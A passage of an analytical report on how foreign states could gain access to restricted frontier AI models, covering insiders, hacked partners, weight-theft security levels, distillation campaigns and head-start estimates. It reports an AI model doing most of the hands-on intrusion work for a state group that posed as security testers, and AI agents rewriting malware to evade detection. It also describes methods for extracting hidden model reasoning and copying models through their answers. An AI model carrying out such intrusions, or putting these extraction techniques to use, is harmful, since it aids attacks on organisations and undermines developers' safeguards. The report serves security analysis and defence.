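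Real members also differ. Suppose that 49 of 50 organisations have a risk of 0.1% each and the remaining one has a risk of 30%. The attacker's overall chance is 33%, and nearly all of it comes from the weak member. Removing 25 of the strong members would lower the figure only to 32%, while removing the weak one would lower it to 5%. A state has the time to find out which member is weakest, and it then doesn't need to try the others.

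This makes the choice of new members more important than their number. In June Glasswing added power, water and healthcare companies. These companies need help securing their software, but RAND had already found that security requirements and resources in their sectors were not enough to keep foreign states out consistently. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. It is unclear how far Anthropic's security requirements for the new members lowered that risk.

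The formula also breaks down when members depend on the same suppliers. Imagine that the only danger were a login service that every member used, with a 1% chance of a break-in. The chance that at least one member falls would then be 1%, however long the list, but a single success could open all of them. In practice a shared supplier comes on top of the members' own weaknesses. If q is the chance of a break-in at the supplier, the attacker's total chance is

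1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

With q at 5% and p at 1%, that is 43% for 50 members. Cutting the list to 10 members lowers it to 14%, but further cuts cannot bring it below 5%. The vendor in the April access was this kind of risk.

Attackers have used shared suppliers to get into many companies at once. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a case from August 2025 in which hackers stole the authentication tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, then used them to copy large amounts of data. The hackers were looking in particular for passwords and access keys that would let them into other systems.

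### Insiders and hacked partners

RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could help an attacker steal a model's weights. Many would also help someone who only wants to use the model for a while. They include stolen passwords, unknown software flaws, compromised suppliers and several kinds of pressure on people.

A recruited insider is the hardest problem for perimeter controls, because the attack can succeed without any control failing. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service has a genuine ID, a passkey and permission to use the model, and can put the service's questions to it during a normal working day. RAND's list of methods covers bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and pressure on the organisation itself. Criminals can offer bribes too, but a state can also threaten an employee's relatives at home or compel a company under its own laws. RAND warns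 that organisations will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by the summer.

In May 2025 RAND held a workshop with 20 experts for the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The participants consistently ranked human spying as the most serious category of threat. The study is about research ideas, which an employee can pass on in conversation, so its ranking may overstate the role of human sources in gaining access to a model. However, one willing user is enough to provide access to a restricted model. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, alleging that he took details of the hardware and software in the company's data centres for training AI. Because he was allegedly an insider, an identity check before granting access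 would not have helped.

A state can also hack a partner from outside. Many Glasswing members have excellent security teams, but RAND names Google and Microsoft, both launch partners, among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Attackers may get in through a device outside the office. According to RAND, the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

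An intelligence service inside a partner's network may not need to use Mythos itself. It could learn about exploitable flaws by reading the vulnerability reports that Glasswing members produce with the model and store until engineers write patches. Controls on the model's accounts would not prevent this. The partner's only protection is to keep the reports secure and patch the flaws quickly.

### Outside evaluators

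Developers let outside specialists test their models, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards removed, because independent tests of dangerous capabilities are of little use without such access. The report by Hurel and colleagues examines how attackers might exploit this arrangement. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, published it in May 2026 with support from Google. It draws on three workshops held in late 2025 and on contributions from 39 experts. The report lists exploitation by state-sponsored groups among the material risks.

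Two of the concerns that Hurel and colleagues raise apply directly to limited release. An attacker may obtain an evaluator's login, or an evaluator's access may stay open after the work ends, so that somebody can keep using it unnoticed. They found that both problems make every other risk worse, whatever kind of access the evaluator has. Their remedies are familiar: hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, regular checks on who still has access, and a checklist for the end of each project.

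The report also distinguishes evaluators by how deeply they can see into a model. Some can only send requests and read the answers, others see part of the model's internal workings, and a few may get the weights. The report rates the risk of model theft as medium for those who can only send requests, since they could train a copy on the answers, and high for those who can read the model's internals. It describes these ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of its examples come from other parts of the technology industry, so it is better evidence of how an evaluator's access could go wrong than of how often it does.

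One of their examples resembles a failed limited-release programme. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where any government could download it. The programmes of 2026 avoid this danger by not giving partners the weights, but other people can still use a model through an evaluator's access, as reportedly happened in April. Ending evaluators' access would remove this weak point, but governments and customers would lose the independent tests that help them learn what these models can do.

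### Stealing the weights

A copy of the weights would be far more useful to a state than a login, because the state could run the model without the developer's filters and logs. RAND explains that, besides the weights, the thief would need only enough computing power and the model's architecture. The computing power for a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might work it out from them.

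Model weights are much harder to steal than a password. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so moving them out of a data centre takes time and creates traffic that a defender can watch for or slow down. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limiting transfer speeds. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would fail to stop a thief and would get in the way of legitimate work. Hacking a partner would not give an attacker the weights, so the attacker has to go through the developer or a cloud company that hosts the model.

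RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each designed to stop the attackers in the tier with the same number. The first two consist mostly of good industry practice. SL3, meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, limits how many people can reach the weights, restricts them to narrow software interfaces, and adds decoys for intruders. SL4 targets most ordinary state operations and requires four independent layers of protection, some built into hardware. It also requires confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a chip is working on it.

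SL5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It requires eight independent layers of security, and weights kept on a network with no connection to the outside world except when the model is in production. RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts consulted thought the SL3 measures would be sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

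A model that hundreds of organisations use over the internet cannot have the isolation that gives SL5 much of its strength. RAND said developers would need further research to serve customers and meet SL5 at the same time. The levels concern the theft of weights, and RAND left the misuse of legitimate interfaces outside its study. A developer could guard its weights perfectly while its model still answered a spy who had logged in as a bank's engineer.

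The lower levels of RAND's scale matter too. If Bloomberg's account of the events in April is right, even the basic measures were missing on that route. SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, already includes giving each user the least access they need and restricting account sharing. SL2 adds reviews of vendors' security. Anthropic may protect its weights far better than it protected that route, but an attacker who only wants answers from the model will look for the less protected of the two.

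### What developers aim for

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the first half of 2026, put the security of the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is an informed estimate, and outsiders have little information to check it against. If it is right, the companies are prepared for criminal syndicates and insiders acting alone, but not for a determined state.

Anthropic drew a similar line in its ASL-3 security standard, which it first applied to a model in May 2025. The standard aimed to protect weights from most attackers, including organised criminals. Anthropic openly excluded the attackers of most concern here, state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with novel attacks or by compromising its staff.

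Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and the new version relies on a published roadmap of goals and on regular risk reports. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes the roadmap as a rare public commitment but notes that it "lays bare the gap" between the company's current security and its target for about a year later. Readers can hold Anthropic to these goals. But Mythos Preview went to its first partners less than two months after the rewrite, with most of the year before the target date still remaining.

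Some of this work has begun, according to the commentary, which identifies two relevant measures in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One, which RAND lists under SL4, allows only approved programs to run on certain systems. The other limits how fast data can leave the network, but Anthropic enforces that limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce it. The commentary also reports signs that OpenAI was taking similar steps, though less public detail was available.

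Under OpenAI's safety framework, models at the critical level "require additional safeguards (safety and security controls) during development", whether or not the company releases them. According to the commentary, the framework describes the extra security vaguely or not at all. At the time of that criticism, OpenAI had not yet rated any model critical for cybersecurity. It has since given that rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, both of which it shares with selected customers, so what the extra security consists of is now a practical question.

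RAND's newer study suggests that the top levels remain a long way off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They identified 44 methods of attack and concluded that reaching the two highest levels would change how a company operates, including by restricting researchers' travel and communication, and might be impossible without government help. Stolen techniques are useful only to a state with the computers, data and engineers to apply them, but such a state could gain more from them than from a few months' use of Mythos, because they would help it build later models of its own.

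### The suspected China-linked access

The most direct public claim that a foreign power has gained access to a limited-release model dates from 13 June 2026, when the news site Semafor published *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It reported that the US government had restricted access to Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. The claim came from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It was unclear how the White House had learned of the access, which organisation was involved and how it had gained access.

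Other outlets repeated the story without adding a source. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) attributed it to Semafor and added the words "if confirmed". It also named the model as Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June, whereas Albergotti had written of "Mythos", which Anthropic had launched in April. The difference may be important because the government acted on 12 June. If the group used Mythos 5, it got in within three days, but if it used Mythos Preview, the April release, it may have had two months.

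Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when the two sides discussed the restrictions and the jailbreak that the president's adviser David Sacks said had prompted them. That leaves open whether anyone had got in. Officials may have withheld classified information or thought the suspicion too weak to mention, or the source may have been wrong. I would expect officials who believed a Chinese group had a working login to tell the company that could shut it off, so the reply counts somewhat against the report. But it doesn't refute the report, because an agency watching the group might have wanted the login left open.

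The politics are also a reason for caution. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and Sacks had publicly accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Suspected Chinese access would have made the government's decision easier to defend. We don't know the source's identity or motives. The report still deserves more weight than Lindner's inference because it concerns a specific suspicion among people who may have seen intelligence, but a suspicion relayed by one anonymous person is far from proof.

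"China-linked" is also a loose description that could mean an intelligence service, a company, a criminal group or some students. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, for example, describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Martin reported that Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic (2026) also lists suspected state-sponsored groups among those it had caught misusing Claude over the previous six months. These cases are good evidence that such groups want what the models offer. But Anthropic also sells Claude models to the public, so the cases are not evidence that any of these groups got into a limited-release programme.

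### The TA419 phishing campaigns

In October the security company Proofpoint described the methods of an espionage group it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group has targeted people at think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors since at least April 2025. In February 2026 it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for views on the military's use of Claude. In July it posed as a former White House science official and as a well-known economist, and invited people to join an advisory committee on AI policy.

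The July emails contained no link and did not ask for a password. The group sent a link only after someone replied, and it led to an imitation Microsoft login page. The page could capture both the victim's password and the session, the record that keeps a user logged in. A victim could therefore pass a genuine second check, such as a code on a phone, and still hand over the account.

Proofpoint named no victims, did not say whether any account was compromised, and did not tie the group directly to the Chinese government. The known targets were policy experts, and nothing suggests that the group was after Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced in February. Still, an approved user at a Glasswing partner could receive the same kind of email. A passkey would protect her login from the fake page, but it would not stop her from answering a polite stranger's questions about her work, and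 a recruiter could begin that way.

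## Fraudulent accounts and copying a model through its answers

TA419's fake login page could take over an existing account. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, Chinese AI companies reach American models more simply, by opening thousands of accounts under false names or buying access from resellers who do so, and train their own models on the answers. A government that can use a good enough copy has less need to steal the original model's weights.

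### How distillation works

Engineers call the model being copied the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. The copier starts with a student that can already write and solve problems to some degree, and with a large collection of prompts, such as programming tasks. The copier sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, throws out the poor ones and trains the student on the rest.

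A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the copier sent a prompt x and the teacher answered with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make the following sum over all the tokens as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P_θ is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. The sum is large if the student gives the teacher's tokens low probabilities. Over many thousands of answers, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written and to break problems into steps the way the teacher does. An outsider normally sees only the text, while a developer that distils its own model can also train on the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it did not write.

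A teacher can also mark answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts, which the company traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that had Claude do this using a list of criteria. The student can then practise on new problems, and training reinforces whatever earned high marks. Copiers also ask the teacher to write tens of thousands of practice problems.

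Copiers most want the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it often contains steps that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the full reasoning from users. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. In 2026 several groups found that they could put an encrypted copy into a different conversation and get a model to write out the reasoning in plain text, without breaking the encryption.

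Distillation transfers general ability best. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes internal research in which distillation helped a student model towards dangerous cyber and biological capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, likewise warns that a student trained on harmless coding answers may pick up skills useful for attacks. Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the claim is plausible because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing it.

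The teacher's safeguards mostly do not carry over to the student. Training on a model's answers cannot reproduce its classifiers, and the copier can delete any refusals from the training data. The student can learn only what the exchanges contain, and training it takes a large number of advanced chips, which is one reason Anthropic wants the United States to keep restricting their export to China.

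### The campaigns on record

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

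Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that can switch this quickly could make use of even a short period of access.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that by June Anthropic had a larger case, in which it blamed people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, for 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic raised the figure to over 151 million for May to July. The periods overlap, so the figures should not be added. At its peak the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved to another.

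The September report covers Alibaba and six other companies. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies.

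On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the agencies named six companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 from Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report, which includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

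The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered or paid for them. Copying a rival's product to save money does not by itself make a company a state-sponsored adversary, although its government may later use what the company builds.

OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models on 30 September. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first saw a little suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, all following a pattern meant to extract hidden reasoning. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but did not know whether the rest was connected.

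In October the news site The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, none of the three companies had confirmed this. OpenAI had put Astra on general sale in September, so the copying, if it happened, would not have required access to the restricted part of the programme.

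### Denials and evidence

In April the White House accused entities based mainly in China of copying American AI systems on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

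Anthropic has published more detail than OpenAI. It says that technical data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also says that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. But Anthropic has not released the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its own attribution, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". It also did not say how often the attempts succeeded or which models they targeted.

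A paper by outside researchers, dated 10 August, provides evidence that the method works. It describes feeding encrypted reasoning from leading models to weaker models from the same developers, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The paper supports OpenAI's description of the weakness but does not show who exploited it in July.

Several developers and three government agencies accuse largely the same companies, so large campaigns probably took place. These accusations are not fully independent, however, because the developers share their findings with one another and with the government. It is harder to establish how much the copied material improved the Chinese models, because the companies also have capable engineers and their own data, and similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other.

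### Could such a campaign hide in a restricted programme?

Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. All the campaigns in its September report targeted models on general sale, where an attacker whose account is banned can open another false one. To distil a restricted model, an attacker would have to take over an approved account or join the programme under a convincing false identity.

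At Alibaba's peak, each account sent about 850 exchanges a day (3 million divided by 3,500). Other campaigns spread the work more thinly:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Length | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, June count | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
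| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July spike | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that Anthropic counted the exchanges and accounts over the same ten days. Six requests a day from one account looks like ordinary use, so a developer that examined each account separately would miss most of these campaigns. Anthropic instead looks for similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across many accounts.

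Glasswing had about 200 organisations in the summer. Alibaba's peak volume, spread evenly among them, would come to 15,000 exchanges per organisation per day. A large software company with AI agents scanning its code could legitimately send that many requests. But the copier would need access to all 200 organisations to keep the rate that low. With access to only ten, it would have to send 300,000 a day through each, and Anthropic could telephone the member and ask what it was doing. A hijacked member is also much harder to replace than a false account.

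The bill would be another warning, because a bank might overlook a few thousand dollars of unexpected use but would notice a bill for millions of exchanges. At Mythos Preview's prices, an exchange with 2,000 tokens in each direction costs 30 cents. Three million exchanges in a day would cost $900,000, and 151 million would cost about $45 million, nearly half of the usage credits that Anthropic had promised Glasswing's participants. The assumed length is only illustrative, and many programming exchanges are much longer.

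Copying on Alibaba's scale is therefore unlikely to stay hidden in a programme of 200 known organisations, but it becomes easier to hide as programmes grow. OpenAI's scheme already has thousands of security professionals, and 5,000 users could produce Alibaba's peak volume with 600 exchanges each.

Adversaries can also try to copy a limited-release model through its public version. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so anyone with an ordinary Fable account is already querying the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

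This is encouraging about direct requests for hacking skills, but less so about general reasoning, which Fable has to show its customers to be useful. The filters also divert requests that look like distillation, but if Anthropic's research is right, even harmless exchanges could pass on some of what the company is trying to restrict.

### How little might be enough

A copier that wanted only the restricted model's hacking skills would need far less data. DeepSeek's campaign in the February disclosure involved 150,000 exchanges, and Google reported a campaign against Gemini of over 100,000, according to The Decoder. One account sending 850 exchanges a day would take about six months to collect 150,000, and ten such accounts would take 18 days. At the price assumed above, 150,000 exchanges would cost $45,000.

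Zhipu's work before the release of its GLM 5.3 model suggests what such a copier would ask for. Its researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, had the other American company's model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. With an unrestricted model, this approach would yield complete worked examples of attacks, without the refusals and diverted answers that hindered Zhipu when it used Fable. An approved tester might send similar requests every day.

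No published figure shows how many examples would be enough. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the smallest campaign it counted had 150,000 exchanges. A student model trained on a few thousand examples would probably get better at similar tasks without matching the teacher model at long, unfamiliar operations. That narrow improvement might still be useful to an intelligence service with particular targets.

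### Defences against copying

Developers try to identify copiers and make the data they collect less useful. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and it investigates which company is behind a network of proxy accounts so that it can ban all the accounts together. It can also require customers it suspects to prove their identity. Claude now gives users summaries of its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1, new accounts that connect through software cannot alter the earlier part of a conversation to trick the model into revealing the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI has closed a route that let users decode the reasoning from one conversation in another, and it holds back output that might expose reasoning while it checks that output. Later sections cover canary tokens, which can mark a model's outputs.

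According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. It also reported that the reasoning tokens extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. Those ranges are mathematically equivalent, so they may describe the same measurement. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and IBTimes UK cites no independent check. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, so a copier that learned to avoid detection would make the defences look more successful.

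Even if the claim is right, the remainder is substantial. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, almost as many as Anthropic counted for all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total then. Some copying may also have moved elsewhere. The Information's sources said Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser.

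OpenAI's tests make that explanation plausible. In November OpenAI reported that automated attackers had recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request to the original GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average. With new safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate fell to 0.2%. For reasoning from the request still in progress, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with six attacking models, and a patient human team might find methods the models missed. One Chinese company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, found that a few worked, and built a larger campaign on those.

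After the providers acknowledged the independent researchers' August findings, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is good evidence that the providers closed the particular routes described in the paper, but it can't confirm that copying fell by 90% overall.

Hiding the reasoning may also achieve less than developers hope. In another internal study, OpenAI trained one student on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on what ordinary users see, including summaries of the reasoning. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After a further round, OKdiario reports, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and with less, the other student did better. OpenAI still thinks the results suggest that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of attack skills. The results also suggest that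 a copier can learn a great deal from ordinary answers, which a developer can't withhold from paying customers.

### Using a model without copying it

The known espionage groups have mostly used American models directly. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Claude then did most of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, and the group broke into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts after it noticed the activity, but its sign-up checks had not kept the group out.

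Its September report describes GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation. The operation's methods and targets fit those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole designs for a drone's vision system. Claude helped it find targets, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen data. When security products detected the operation's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

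The Chinese-speaking group that included two students, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated research programmes found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in one month. Anthropic calls the work espionage and says some of the material the group gathered matched state intelligence priorities, but the report does not establish that a government directed the work.

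Ordinary account checks, which mainly test whether a customer can pay and appears to be in a permitted country, worked poorly in these cases. Some users did not need an account at all. Anthropic believes one person affiliated with the Chinese military was using Moonshot's Kimi to analyse camera footage of an individual when Moonshot passed the requests to Claude. In a separate check of 30 days of activity by institutions in adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served weapons work. The company concluded that such researchers routinely evade its controls, including by abusing arrangements under which it keeps no customer data.

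A restricted programme avoids much of this problem, because a stranger with a false name and a stolen card cannot sign up. It is more exposed to the theft of legitimate users' access. In September Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, that tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several companies' models. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, without success.

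The criminals failed to reach the restricted model with false accounts and stolen customer keys. The hobbyists who reached Mythos in April seem to have had less technical skill, but one of them already had a contractor's permission, and they reportedly got in through a vendor's legitimate access. Anthropic did not date the criminals' attempts, so they may have run into controls that it added after April.

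An intelligence service with such access might have little reason to make a copy. It would have the original model's full ability at once, without collecting training data or running a laboratory, and it could keep any vulnerabilities the model found. A few thousand requests to examine software would also look much more like a Glasswing member's normal work than an attempt to extract the model's reasoning would.

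An intelligence service would still risk exposure through the developer's logs. Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database in requests that DeepSeek had passed to Claude. A service that can't accept that risk could leave the copying to commercial companies and download the models they publish, as some intruders already do.

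## How much time a restriction buys

A restriction can be useful even if it eventually fails. Suppose a browser maker uses Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its browser in April and ships a repair in May, and a foreign intelligence service gets hold of the same model in July. The service may find the same flaw, but it can exploit it only on computers whose owners haven't installed the update. The best argument for limited release is therefore that developers can accept that a model will leak or that rivals will catch up, provided the repairs come first. Whether they do depends on how long an adversary goes without the model's abilities and how long defenders take to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed.

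### The expected head start

The head start against a given adversary ends when the adversary obtains the restricted model, for instance through a stolen login or a recruited insider, or when it has an equally capable model of its own, whichever comes first. Copying through distillation can help it get its own model sooner.

Let G be the number of months until the adversary has a model equal to the restricted one, and let h be the monthly rate at which it breaks into the restricted one. If a month is split into n short intervals, each with an h/n chance of a break-in, the adversary stays out for the month with probability (1 − h/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−h) as the intervals get shorter. It stays out for t months with probability e^(−ht).

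Each short slice of time before G counts towards the head start only if the adversary is still shut out. To get the average, we weight each slice by that probability and add up all the slices from 0 to G:

Expected head start = ∫₀ᴳ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hG)) / h

Nobody outside the programmes knows h, so the rates below are only illustrative. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in the first month, and a rate of 0.5 means about 39%.

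| Rate of compromise (h) | G = 4 months | G = 6 months | G = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.8 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months |
| 0.1 | 3.3 months | 4.5 months | 7.0 months |
| 0.5 | 1.7 months | 1.9 months | 2.0 months |

The head start lasts nearly as long as the gap, G, if a break-in is unlikely, but its average can never exceed 1/h months, however far behind the adversary's own models are. At h = 0.5 that limit is two months, and widening the gap from 6 months to 12 adds only about three days. Export controls on chips, which might lengthen G, would therefore add little to the head start of a programme with weak logins. By contrast, cutting h from 0.1 to 0.02 gains about two weeks even with a gap of only four months.

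The head start also varies widely around the averages. With G at 6 months, it has a 55% chance of lasting the full six months at h = 0.1, but only a 5% chance at h = 0.5.

In practice h isn't constant. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April reportedly did so on the first day, which suggests the risk is high at launch, before the developer has found the gaps in its controls. The risk may rise again as more organisations and suppliers join. The formula also treats any access as ending the head start, but a developer can close a stolen account once it discovers the theft.

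### How far behind other models are

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (G. Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's internal tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI, which compares models across general benchmarks, puts the open-weight lag at about four months.

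If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview, which launched on 7 April, between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic was more optimistic. It estimated in June that many other companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

These lags are only a rough guide to when a particular government will catch up. Epoch's figure is not specific to hacking. The institute's evidence on long attacks comes from a handful of simulated networks, and Commey notes that the institute considers this evidence weaker than its set of 70 narrower tasks. Both lags also compare release dates, so a state with early access to a domestic laboratory's unreleased models would catch up sooner, while one that had to build its own tools around a downloaded model would take longer. An average lag can also miss the ability that matters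 most, since a model may match Mythos at writing scripts and still be much worse at finding unknown flaws.

The institute also estimated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using the weaker DeepSeek model could therefore make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

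### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities under Project Glasswing covers discoveries, not repairs. Mozilla's figure for Firefox covers both. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites Mozilla's report that it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in the browser with Mythos Preview, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had the advantages of owning the code, employing people who know it, and being able to send an update to most users automatically.

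Many other partners are less able to repair flaws quickly. Finding flaws mostly takes computing power, and a company can have a model search hundreds of programs at once. For each finding, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, reach whoever maintains the code, write a patch and test that it breaks nothing else. After the maker ships the patch, every customer has to install it. A team that repairs ten flaws a week would need 27 weeks, or more than six months, to get through a list as long as Mozilla's.

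Landolt and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Edgescan in which software companies took 63 days on average to repair a known vulnerability. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, so an average company that learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement would only just have finished repairing it. However, Fable's safeguards kept most of the model's hacking ability from ordinary customers.

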